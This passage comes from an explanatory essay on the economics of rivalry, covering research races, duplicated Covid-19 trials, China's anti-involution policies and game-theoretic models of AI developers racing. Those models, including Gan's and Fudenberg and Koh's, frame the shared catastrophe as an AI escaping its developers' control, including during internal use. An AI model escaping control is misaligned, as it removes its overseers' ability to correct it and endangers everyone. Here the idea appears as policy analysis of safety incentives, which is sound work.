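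The ranking result is surprising, because comparison alone had made Böhm and Rockenbach's students more generous. A likely reason is that the fruit pickers, unlike the students, could choose their groups. Once rankings mattered, pickers became more likely to team up with people of similar ability than with friends. Friends have a reason to work hard for each other even when the pay rule allows slacking, and the new teams lost some of that motivation. The evidence comes from one farm in one season, but it suggests that publishing a league table can do harm.

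It also complicates the design-fault view. The farm's workers had already partly solved free riding by working with friends, and the managers might not have known this until the rankings disrupted it. A designer who replaces competition with a carefully chosen measure may do similar damage.

### What the extra effort produces

The studies of working people all measure output that somebody wants, such as ore, concrete or fruit, whereas many laboratory contests do not. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between experiments in which rivalry helps and those in which it wastes money.

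Whether a rival leaves a group better off depends on what the extra effort produces. Among the Finnish students, a rival group raised the average contribution to the common pot from 51 units out of 200 to 133, and this left the students better off because the pot doubled whatever they gave. If the pot had produced nothing and contributions had served only to beat the other group, the same increase in giving would have cut average earnings by more than half, from 149 units to 67.

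Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010) tested the wasteful kind of contest in *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, using the rules of Tullock's model. Some players competed alone and others in groups of four. Every member of the winning group received the full prize, regardless of how much they had spent.

Free riding reduces waste in such a game. Suppose two groups of four compete, and each member of the winning group gets 100. Members who think only of their own 100 will stop spending when another unit is no longer worth it to them, and will spend less if the others spend more. In Tullock's model, the whole group then spends 25, the same as one person playing alone. If the members act together, they count all 400 that the group could win and spend 100. Two groups of selfish members therefore waste 50 in total competing for a prize of 400, while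 two groups of perfectly loyal members waste 200.

The players in the experiment were much closer to the loyal kind. Individuals spent more than the model predicts, and groups spent far more than individuals. When the researchers let members punish each other, spending rose further. Punishment often helps in common-pot games because it pushes free riders to contribute to something that benefits the group, but here it pushed them to contribute to a contest with another group.

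Some of this overspending may be less foolish than it looks, because a student may find the thrill of winning worth a few coins. The sums were also small, and a company that overspent at this rate every year would eventually run out of money. But that risk constrains governments at war and political parties at elections less, and they do reward members for loyalty.

Competition may even produce loyalty. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018) found in *The Origins of Human Prosociality* that people who work in more competitive industries are more likely to say that most people can be trusted. In the United States, trust rose in states where banking deregulation had increased competition between firms. German workers who moved to more competitive industries became more trusting, and so did people the researchers placed in competing groups in a laboratory.

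They favour a selection explanation, in which firms whose members cooperate do better when competition is strong, so cooperative habits spread and people carry them outside work. This would be a benefit of rivalry that productivity figures don't include. But the survey question measures only trust, and people who say they trust others do not necessarily treat them well. Easier credit could also have made people in the deregulated states more optimistic about each other, whether or not their employers had more rivals. And in the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, competing groups cared less about outsiders.

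If competition makes groups more cooperative, whether that benefits everyone else depends on what the groups do. A mining crew that works together better extracts more ore, and a rival mine's crew can do the same. If two rival firms' advertising departments each work together better, they may just spend more to cancel out each other's efforts. Research is harder to classify, because the patents that Aghion and colleagues counted could record discoveries that nobody else would have made, or ones that a rival would have made a month later.

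## How much research effort goes into duplication and haste

If a rival would have made the same discovery a month later, the winner's work gets the public that discovery only a month sooner, however much the work cost. Mining rarely has this problem, because a second ton of ore is as useful as the first. Developing AI models is more like research than mining, because companies pay for experiments that may fail and competitors can often copy what works. Research is therefore the best place to look for the kind of waste AI developers might produce.

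### Too little research and too much

Business stealing leads firms to do too much research, while spillovers, meaning knowledge that others can use without paying for it, lead them to do too little.

Suppose a battery maker spends £1 million on research and earns an extra £1.2 million as a result, £300,000 of which comes from rivals' lost profits. Other firms learn techniques from it that are worth £1.5 million to them. Society gains £2.4 million, twice as much as the firm. But if nobody else had learned anything, and £900,000 of the firm's extra earnings had come from rivals, society would have got back only £300,000 from the £1 million spent.

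The economists Glenn Loury, in 1979, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, in 1980, modelled races in which the first firm to make a discovery gets a patent and the others get nothing. Suppose that the discovery is worth 100, each lab must pay 10 to start looking for it and succeeds at an average rate of once in ten years, and future value is discounted at 5% a year. With n labs, the discovery is worth 100 × 0.1n/(0.1n + 0.05) on average, and each lab can expect an equal share of this. One lab produces a net value of 57, two produce 60 and three produce 56, so two is best. But labs will keep joining as long as they expect to win more than 10, so nine will enter. Going from two labs to nine cuts the average wait from five years to 13 months. This is worth about 15, but the seven extra labs cost 70, so the net value drops from 60 to about 5.

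In the earlier example of parallel teams, a second team could rescue a project that would otherwise have failed. In these models, even a single lab would eventually succeed, so extra labs only save time. The models also assume that a lab's past work doesn't improve its present chances. Hill and Stein (2025) point out in *Race to the Bottom* that under this assumption no lab can visibly pull ahead, so they all keep competing hard.

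The waste in this example depends on the winner collecting the full value of the discovery. If others copy it and the winner can keep only 30 of the 100, two labs enter, which happens to be the right number. If the winner can keep 20, only one enters, and if it can keep 10, nobody starts. So a patent needs to be strong enough to get the work done without being so generous that it causes a race.

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt included both errors in a 1992 theory of economic growth, for which they shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. In their model, each new product drives out the one before. If a firm's new engine earns £11 million a year and replaces one that earned £10 million, the firm counts the whole £11 million as its gain, though £10 million of it used to go to the old engine's maker. But the firm will not be paid when later inventors build on its engine. The Royal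 Swedish Academy of Sciences stressed that either effect may be larger, depending on the market and the period.

### Which error is larger

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, tried to settle this for American firms. They used the fields in which firms held patents to measure how close they were in technology, and the industries in which they sold to measure how close they were in the market. Intel and Apple, for example, patent in many of the same fields, but Intel sells chips and Apple mostly sells devices.

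Firms did better when others with similar technology spent more on research, a sign that knowledge spreads between firms. They also lost value when others selling similar products spent more, a sign that research takes business from rivals. The benefit from spreading knowledge was much larger than this loss, and the total return to society from research was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it.

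A new scientific opportunity could also lead firms with similar technology to spend more and do better at the same time, even if they learn nothing from each other. To account for this, the researchers used changes in federal and state tax breaks, which made research cheaper for some firms for reasons unrelated to such opportunities. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and found that the return to society had risen from about three to about four times the private return.

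So American firms seem to do too little research overall, and a policy that reduced rivalry by cutting all research would probably do harm. But we can't infer much about any one race from an average over firms' whole budgets. An industry can do too little research in total and still have too many firms working on the same problem.

Spillovers may also be hard to get without crowding. A crowded field has more duplication, but more people can learn from each result. Smaller firms' research brought lower returns to society because these firms worked in technological niches, where few others could use what they learned.

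### Racing to publish a protein

Scientists at universities compete mainly for credit, and the first to publish gets most of it. Hill and Stein studied how this affects structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins. A team grows crystals of a protein, X-rays them, and builds a model that fits the data. It then deposits the model in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records when the team collected its data and when it deposited the model, and scores the model's quality by measures such as the finest detail the X-rays could show.

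Hill and Stein could not observe how worried each team was about rivals, so they estimated how attractive each protein had looked before anyone solved it. They used facts such as the protein's type, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. The predictions explained only about 18% of the variation in the papers' citation ranks, but they still separated the proteins that many teams wanted from those that few did.

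The sample contained about 20,000 proteins, each counted when a team first solved its structure. Hill and Stein compared proteins ranked near the top for predicted importance with those near the bottom. The top-ranked proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a race that two teams were both close to finishing. Teams also worked less carefully on them, taking about two and a half months less, out of nearly two years, and producing results about 0.7 standard deviations worse.

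Allowing for protein size, which strongly predicts difficulty, changed the result by only about a tenth, so difficulty probably explains little of the lower quality of work on attractive proteins. Hill and Stein also used structural-genomics consortia as a comparison group. Governments funded these consortia to solve as wide a variety of proteins as possible. They cared less about being first, and published papers on only 19% of their structures. Their work was also worse on attractive proteins, but the gap was much smaller. The difference between the two gaps suggests that competition lowers quality by about 0.4 standard deviations. This may be an underestimate, since the consortia probably cared about credit too.

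On average, the consortia went from X-ray data to a deposited structure over a year faster than other labs. Their proteins were somewhat simpler, and they often skipped writing a paper, whereas other labs usually held a structure back until they had a draft ready to submit. So competition for credit can make scientists rush their work and still delay its release.

Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine finishing a project. Those told that another team was probably working on the same thing expected to take 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that nobody else was. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating the main experiment. Surveys in other sciences gave similar answers. Answers about an imaginary project are weak evidence by themselves, but these match what the archive shows.

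### What the haste cost

A rough model may be good enough to show what a protein does, but designing a drug usually takes a more detailed one. By one common standard, about 35% of the structures from ordinary labs were not detailed enough for drug design. Later teams made up about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, but the first improvement took three years on average. It was also expensive, because a team that wants a more detailed structure usually has to grow a new crystal and start again.

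Assuming that a protein structure costs about $120,000 to determine, Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971 on redoing rushed work. Under other cost assumptions, the range widens to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

The higher figures are almost certainly too high, because they count every repeated structure, including those no better than the original. Even the lower figures include some repeats that might have happened without a race, as equipment improved. The estimates also don't subtract the benefit of having a rough structure early. But they leave out drug delays caused by the lack of a good enough model, which could matter more than the cost of the repeated experiments.

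Structural biologists once had a custom that kept some of the benefits of competition and avoided much of this waste. Any number of labs could try to crystallise a protein, which was the uncertain part. Once a lab announced that it had succeeded, others usually left it to finish. The remaining work was fairly predictable, so extra teams would have added little. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and structural biologists now tend to keep quiet about what they are working on.

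Another remedy is to reduce the penalty for finishing second. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that projects that finish second are nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal and their papers get 21% fewer citations. Some journals have promised not to penalize a paper if a rival's came out a few weeks earlier. This gives scientists less reason to rush but also less reason to work hard. Hill and Stein do not claim to know how much competition science should have.

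Scientists also compete for grants before the research starts. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) models this competition as a contest. In the extreme case, where reviewers judge perfectly and fund only one proposal out of many, the effort of applying uses up the whole value of the grant. Reviewers who make mistakes reduce this waste, presumably because polishing a proposal then improves its chances less. The model shows how the waste could arise but doesn't measure how many hours scientists lose.

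### Thousands of Covid-19 trials

Duplication was easier to see in the search for Covid-19 treatments. *Drug Trial That Could Actually Produce Covid Treatments* (2021) summarises a count by Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration, which covered trials registered worldwide up to November 2020. The trials had 2,895 arms (groups of patients who receive a particular treatment). Only about 5% of the arms belonged to trials that were randomised and large enough to give a usable answer.

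*How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* gives a less severe count. It used different criteria and rated 29.9% of early trials on one American registry as informative. On either count, doctors were unlikely to learn much from most of the trials.

The main problem was that most trials were too small. *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* calculates that if a fifth of untreated patients die, a trial needs 906 patients in each arm to have a good chance of detecting a drug that prevents a quarter of the deaths. The typical randomised trial planned for 134. Seven such trials use about as many patients as one adequate trial, but each will probably miss the effect. Researchers can combine the results of small trials afterwards, but only if the trials used similar doses and measured similar things. Many trials also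 tested the same drugs. In the first half of 2020, one in six involved hydroxychloroquine or its close relative chloroquine.

Britain put much of its effort into RECOVERY, a large trial that hospitals across the country joined. Its organisers wrote the plan in two days, according to *COVID-19 clinical trials*. By June 2020 they had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved the lives of seriously ill patients. Applied Clinical Trials' *Where are the therapeutics to combat COVID-19* notes that they also found hydroxychloroquine did not help.

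Testing several drugs in one trial reduces administration, and it also requires fewer patients because the drugs can share a comparison group. Four separate trials with 906 patients in each arm need 7,248 patients, while one trial with four drugs and a shared comparison group needs about 4,530. The government also had an independent panel choose which drugs the large British trials should test. Chinnery, Bonnet and You (2021), in *Choosing drugs for UK COVID-19 treatment trials*, credit the panel with preventing duplication and speeding up recruitment, and think this approach could work for other diseases.

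It is unclear how much of the waste elsewhere came from rivalry. Many doctors probably just wanted to test something on the patients they had. But a researcher usually gets more credit for leading a small trial than for adding 200 patients to someone else's, which is a reason to duplicate work even without trying to beat anyone. The comparison with RECOVERY mainly shows the value of coordination.

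Central organisation did not always work, either. BioCentury's *Mastering master protocols* examined 16 trials designed to test several treatments under one plan, and found that RECOVERY and REMAP-CAP, an international trial, stood out from the rest in how much they achieved. Citing only RECOVERY therefore makes central organisation look more reliable than it was.

### When one committee decides

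In a single programme, one wrong choice can stop everything. If every hospital joins the same trial, a useful drug may go untested because the panel choosing the drugs rejects it, and a flaw in the plan may spoil every result. The panel for one American programme, ACTIV-6, had to reduce 1,500 suggestions to 30 and then to four. Even a good panel will get some of these choices wrong, as the leaders of the atomic bomb project did when they turned down thermal diffusion.

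ACTIV-6, a trial of cheap existing drugs for people in the early stages of Covid-19, also started late. Woodcock said in 2021 that it should probably have begun earlier. David Boulware, a physician involved in the trial, blamed the previous American administration's lack of interest. The government was the only likely sponsor, because companies make little money from drugs that are no longer under patent.

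A few large trials under different leadership reduce both problems, and two or three can check each other's results at far less cost than two thousand small ones. Before the pandemic, organisers designed the REMAP-CAP trial to study pneumonia, and they adapted it when Covid-19 arrived. It found that tocilizumab and sarilumab, two drugs that suppress inflammation, helped patients. Independent trials can also correct a hopeful first impression. An American trial run with help from the manufacturer found that remdesivir shortened the illness, but the World Health Organization's large Solidarity trial found that it did not improve survival.

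### China's campaign against "involution"

The Chinese government is trying to reduce rivalry in whole industries. It uses the word "involution" for competition in which firms work harder and charge less but none gets ahead. It stepped up its campaign against involution in 2025, and the main targets include electric cars, solar panels and online services such as food delivery.

Many of the measures are meant to stop firms from selling at a loss. In September 2026 the state planning agency and the market regulator published a single method for deciding when a manufacturer's low prices are illegal (Yu, 2026, *China Sets Cost Rules to Curb Industrial Price Wars*). *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (Caixin Global, 2026) describes new standards for solar firms' energy use and cost calculations, which are also meant to speed up mergers and closures. A month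 earlier, eight large producers of polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels, had promised not to sell below a cost benchmark (Zhang, 2026, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*).

Carmakers promised in 2025 to pay suppliers within 60 days, after complaints that late payments were financing the carmakers' price cuts. Officials summoned the big food-delivery companies, which were spending heavily on discounts to take customers from each other. A revised law now forbids online platforms from making merchants sell below cost.

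The results so far are modest. In September 2026, polysilicon still sold below its average production cost, according to China Economic Review's *Beijing moves to rein in solar price war* (2026). That same month, Yu's *China's EV boom enters a phase of overcapacity cleanup* (2026) described an electric-car industry only beginning to deal with its surplus factories.

Some critics think the Chinese government has misunderstood the problem. Sorensen, in *China Says It Has Too Much Competition*, argues that China has too few customers because its households cannot afford what its factories make. China is on track to produce five to eight times as many solar panels as it is expected to need at home. Sorensen warns that price rules only manage this gap and that putting off deeper reform will make it more expensive. In CKGSB Knowledge's *Anti-Involution & Domestic Demand*, the economist Li Wei also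 calls for structural reform.

A price war is also less wasteful than it looks to the firms in it. A solar company that sells a panel at a loss is transferring money to the buyer. The waste comes from building factories that nobody needs, and a minimum price can prolong it by keeping weak producers in business. This may be why officials have combined the price rules with energy standards that could force some of these producers to close. An agreement among eight producers not to sell below a benchmark also looks a lot like a cartel, and customers can't easily tell whether it is preventing waste or just raising prices.

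The government had itself encouraged much of the building through years of industrial policy and support for electric cars. Those policies and the fierce competition that came with them produced an industry that other countries have struggled to match. The British data that Aghion and colleagues studied suggest that firms patent less once profit margins fall well below 5%, so Chinese firms that sell at a loss might innovate more if they had fewer rivals. But that finding comes from other industries in another country several decades ago, and officials in Beijing have no reliable way to work out how many carmakers can close before the survivors feel too little pressure to innovate.

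## What models and an experiment say about AI developers racing each other

A carmaker that builds too many factories loses its own money and its lenders'. An AI developer that rushes might do more harm, because some researchers fear that it could lose control of a powerful system and cause a catastrophe that ruins everyone, including its rivals. Testing this in practice would be dangerous, so economists have mostly studied the problem with models. The models' results differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous and whether developers should be able to see each other's progress. They differ largely because the models use different assumptions about who bears the damage and whether rivals can react to each other.

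### Cutting safety to finish first

Most of the later papers cite *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (a disaster is certain if it wins) to 1 (no risk). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a losing team, where e is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

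Suppose two teams know each other's skill and one leads by 0.2. If enmity is at its maximum of 1, the other team thinks the leader's victory is as bad as a disaster, so it will take any risk to overtake. The leader can then be sure of winning only if it cuts its care to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.4, the leader can be sure of winning with a care level of 0.5. The other team then gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by letting the leader win, and at most 0.3 by overtaking, because it would have to be 0.2 less careful than the leader. In general, the leader's care equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

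So the most dangerous race is a close one between teams that hate to see each other win. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised that teams also took more risks when they knew more about each other's skill, and even about their own.

### Racing for a prize not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between building AGI sooner and making it safer. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

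To see why, suppose that a firm's chance of being first equals its share of the industry's total speed. A firm without rivals is certain to be first, so extra speed cannot improve its chances. If one of two equal firms becomes 1% faster, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5% in relative terms. With ten equal firms, the rise is about 0.9%. Firms with more rivals therefore have more reason to move resources from safety to speed. This is another form of business stealing, in which firms give up safety to improve their chances at their rivals' expense.

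The model also has a critical number of firms, above which they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. For example, suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, that it has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it, and that every firm loses 300 if there is one. Building AGI then has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20, even for a firm that is sure to win, so a firm without rivals would stop.

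But if a rival will go ahead anyway, staying out is worth −90, because the firm would suffer from a catastrophe with no chance of the prize. Joining the race with an even chance of winning is worth 0.5 × 70 − 90, or −55. Both firms join, although each would prefer that neither did. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." Her co-author Ethan Bueno de Mesquita thinks this could also explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that also binds their rivals would relieve the pressure on them to race.

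Making the catastrophe worse would not stop the race in this example. If each firm lost 3,000 in it, staying out would be worth −900 and joining −865, so a firm would still gain 35 by joining. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same effect in a model of when to release AGI. Because all the players suffer the catastrophe, the loss cancels out of each one's decision about timing, and even a much greater danger does not slow them down.

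This result depends on assuming that one firm's decision to race adds nothing to the danger. If a second firm joining the race instead raises the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 45%, joining is worth 0.5 × 55 − 135, or about −108, which is worse than staying out. So fear of a catastrophe can restrain a firm, but only if it believes that its own work makes the catastrophe noticeably more likely.

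In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, but more dangerous if there are more. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe if there are only a few developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

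A year earlier, one of the three economists had reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players compete by doing something unsafe, and they endanger everyone's survival if they cross an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but each additional one makes the players less reckless. So these models do not settle whether merging five developers into three would make AI safer.

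### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that each developer adds to the risk of a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe at any one of them would ruin them all. It calculates how much delay a developer would accept to reduce that risk. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides once what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

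Delay has two opposite effects on the danger. Safety researchers have more time to learn, so a slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. In Gan's figures, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. But a slower developer also spends more months running each dangerous model. If researchers learned nothing in that time, delay would only add danger. With Gan's figures, the learning reduces the danger by more than the extra months increase it, so delay helps.

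Gan measures danger as a hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet. At full speed, the hazard adds up to 1.39 over the whole takeoff, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.

Now suppose that three developers are level and one of them considers a month's delay. In Gan's main scenario, it would reason as follows:

1. Its profits would arrive a month later, which makes them worth 0.25% less.
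2. It would be less likely to win a prize for commercial leadership. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so falling a month behind cuts its chance of winning from 33.3% to about 31.7%. If the rest of each developer's business is worth 1, the prize is worth 3, and each developer expects to end up with 2 on average. The lower chance of winning therefore costs about 2.5% of what it expects to have.
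3. The delay would remove some hazard, but each developer causes only a third of the industry's total. If a month's delay by everyone would remove a hazard of V, a delay by one developer removes only V/3.

The developer therefore accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means that V must be at least 8.25%.

In general, V must be at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

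Under a common rule, all three developers slow down together, so nobody's chance of winning changes. The benefit to the industry includes all the hazard that the delay removes. The only remaining cost is that profits arrive later, so a month's delay is worthwhile if V is at least r, or 0.25%. This is about one thirty-third of the threshold for a racing developer.

Gan's calculations show how much this could matter:

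| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
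| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule that produces the 6% figure nearly stops research on capability, but the takeoff still ends, mainly because the developers' computing power doubles every six months. A rule that delays the takeoff by no more than a year leaves the chance of catastrophe at almost 50%.

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The judgment Gan used to estimate how much safety research helps comes from the same example. Gan then chose κ so that three racing developers would spend exactly half of their computing power on capability. The model therefore shows how strongly speed would have to affect the prize for developers to race this fast, but it doesn't show that real developers are doing so.

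If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the racing threshold falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, and a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ fits the assumed speed, because developers would want to go faster even if speed didn't help them win the prize. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of such risks are 5% to 10%, though these are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff.

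### Whether the prize or the shared danger is to blame

Developers in this model race because speed helps them win the prize and because most of the hazard they cause falls on their rivals, which is an externality. How much each reason contributes depends on which one we remove first.

If speed no longer affects who wins the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. This is 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would remove, or about 91%. But if each developer first starts to count all the hazard its research adds, including the part that falls on its rivals, its threshold drops to 2.75% and the chance of catastrophe to 33%. Removing the prize's effect after that accounts for only about 39% of the total reduction.

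The two causes multiply each other. When a developer counts only a third of the hazard, every private reason to hurry, including the prize, has three times as much effect. Removing either cause therefore eliminates much of the danger, so attributing 91% of it to the prize would be misleading. The prize's share is 65% when averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, and it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25%.

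One developer's restraint achieves far less than a common rule. If a single developer cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, a firm that can convincingly commit to being careful gives its competitors a reason to slow down, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's model, rivals may also speed up in response to a small slowdown, if the prize is small enough compared with the rest of their business.

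Extra safety work also reduces risk less than it would at a fixed speed, because developers respond by going faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because racing developers would speed up, it would fall only to 66%. If every developer had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, developers would raise the share they devote to capability from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies, which covers safety checks but not pace, to have little effect on speed.

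### If developers published everything

Gan finds that if all developers published their findings about capability at once, they would slow down as much as under a common rule. Publishing would remove both reasons to race, even though sharing a discovery usually helps others move faster.

Publishing discoveries ends the contest because no developer can get ahead. A developer that makes a discovery helps its rivals as much as itself, so each of the three still has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize.

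Sharing technology also changes how a developer weighs the danger. Suppose one of three developers does enough extra research to advance the shared technology by a third of a month. All three then reach the end of the takeoff a third of a month sooner, and all three run the extra risk of developing faster. The developer's benefit and the added hazard are both a third of what they would be for a whole month. The developer therefore faces the same trade-off as the industry, and it slows down whenever a month's delay removes a hazard of more than 0.25%.

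Easy copying gives firms less reason to do research. That could be a problem in the patent races described earlier, where it left firms with too little reason, but it helps in this model, which assumes that developers are doing too much research.

The result holds only if developers publish all their findings immediately. If they publish six months late, they can still gain a six-month lead, and if they keep some research private, they can race on that. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings without publishing their own. The danger in the model is AI escaping its developers' control, so the model does not count the harm that criminals or hostile governments might do with published methods. Today's developers would have to give up most of their secrecy to test the idea, and partial openness might speed up their rivals without ending the race.

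### Two firms that watch each other

The developers in Gan's model choose their speed only once, whereas real companies can watch their rivals and react. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, show that such reactions can make restraint possible without a common rule.

In the model, two firms continually choose how fast to advance their technology, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of the firms' full speed. Both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only when the more advanced firm's technology exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. Each firm's profit grows at rate α as its own technology advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does.

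A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by changing only its own. In the racing equilibrium, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, when both firms are at the safety limit, they advance only as fast as the limit does. If one firm falls behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait for it.

Suppose future profits lose 10% of their value a year (r = 0.10), α − β = 0.05, and safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5). If both firms pace, their profits grow by 0.5 × 5%, or 2.5% a year, and the present value of all their future profits is 1/(0.10 − 0.025), or about 13.3 times this year's profit. If both race, profits grow by 5% a year, but a disaster may end them. With a constant hazard h, racing is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.05 + h) times this year's profit, which equals 13.3 when h is 0.025. Pacing together is therefore better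 than racing together if the hazard is above (1 − g)(α − β), or 2.5% a year in this example. If the hazard grows as the firms get further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing by the same amount.

At an effective hazard of 1%, racing is worth 16.7 and pacing 13.3. A firm can guarantee itself at least the value of racing, whatever its rival does, so no promise to pace will last. A firm that privately believes the danger is small therefore also has a reason to break an agreement, even if its rival is right to worry.

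Above 2.5%, pacing becomes an equilibrium, but racing may remain one too. When both firms slow down, each loses some growth from its own technology but gains because its rival also advances more slowly. A firm that slows down alone loses the growth without that gain. If the firms are level, it may not be any safer either, because its rival will still push the technology past the limit. Only a firm with a lead can reduce the danger by itself, and the effect lasts until its rival catches up.

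Fudenberg and Koh show that racing stops being an equilibrium only when the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. If α is 0.15 and β is 0.10, that threshold is 7.5% a year. Between 2.5% and 7.5%, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race. In one example, a firm with a small lead would earn about 1.5% less by waiting for a rival that keeps racing. For hazards between those two levels, an agreement might help simply by changing what the firms expect of each other.

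Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms give up less speed by staying within the safety limit. In the same example, if safety advanced at 90% of full speed, pacing would become an equilibrium at an effective hazard of only 0.5% a year.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a rival can see a new model only when its developer releases it, a firm can race in secret and build up a lead before the rival responds. With the figures above and a constant hazard of 3% a year, firms can sustain pacing if the delay between building a model and releasing it is at most about 16 months. At a hazard of 4%, they can sustain it even with a delay of more than four years, because a race would be worse for the firm that started it.

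For this reason, Fudenberg and Koh think developers could benefit from letting outside evaluators report on their unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose how careful to be only once and cannot react to what they see later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can speed up when it sees its rival do so, which discourages both from speeding up in the first place. Developers in Gan's model cannot punish a rival this way, which is why Gan thinks a voluntary pledge on speed would fail.

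This more hopeful result assumes that there are only two firms and that both know exactly where the safety limit is. Real developers disagree about how dangerous their current models are, let alone the next ones. The version with secrecy also assumes that a model does no harm before its release, which would be wrong if a developer lost control of a model while using it internally.

### When rivals make AI safer

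Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, concludes that competing firms invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise their joint profit. This seems to contradict most of these models.

Tsoy's firms buy access to a frontier model from a single provider and use it in their own products, rather than building one themselves. A travel agency, for example, might use a chatbot to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency can reduce such mistakes by paying for extra training.

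An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can serve more customers, including some of its rivals'. With five agencies whose services are fairly similar (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that an agency that cuts its own costs gains about 2.3 times as much as all five gain together. The difference is what its rivals lose. Agencies that coordinated would take those losses into account, so they would spend less on safety.

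So business stealing increases safety in this model but reduced it in the race to AGI, because here each agency bears the losses from its own accidents. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. If one agency's chatbot could ruin all five agencies, each would count only its own share of the damage, as Gan's developers do. The agencies also do not race to be first, so they don't lose a prize by spending time on safety.

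Even for ordinary accidents, the result compares competing firms with the same number of firms acting together, so it does not show that adding competitors always improves safety. When more firms enter, each sells less and gains less from reducing its own costs, so total investment in safety can fall. The provider may also invest too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and captures only part of the benefit its safety work brings to the agencies. A developer that sells chatbots and also races to build AGI may therefore have good reason to prevent embarrassing mistakes but much less reason to prevent a catastrophe.

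### An experiment with an imaginary race

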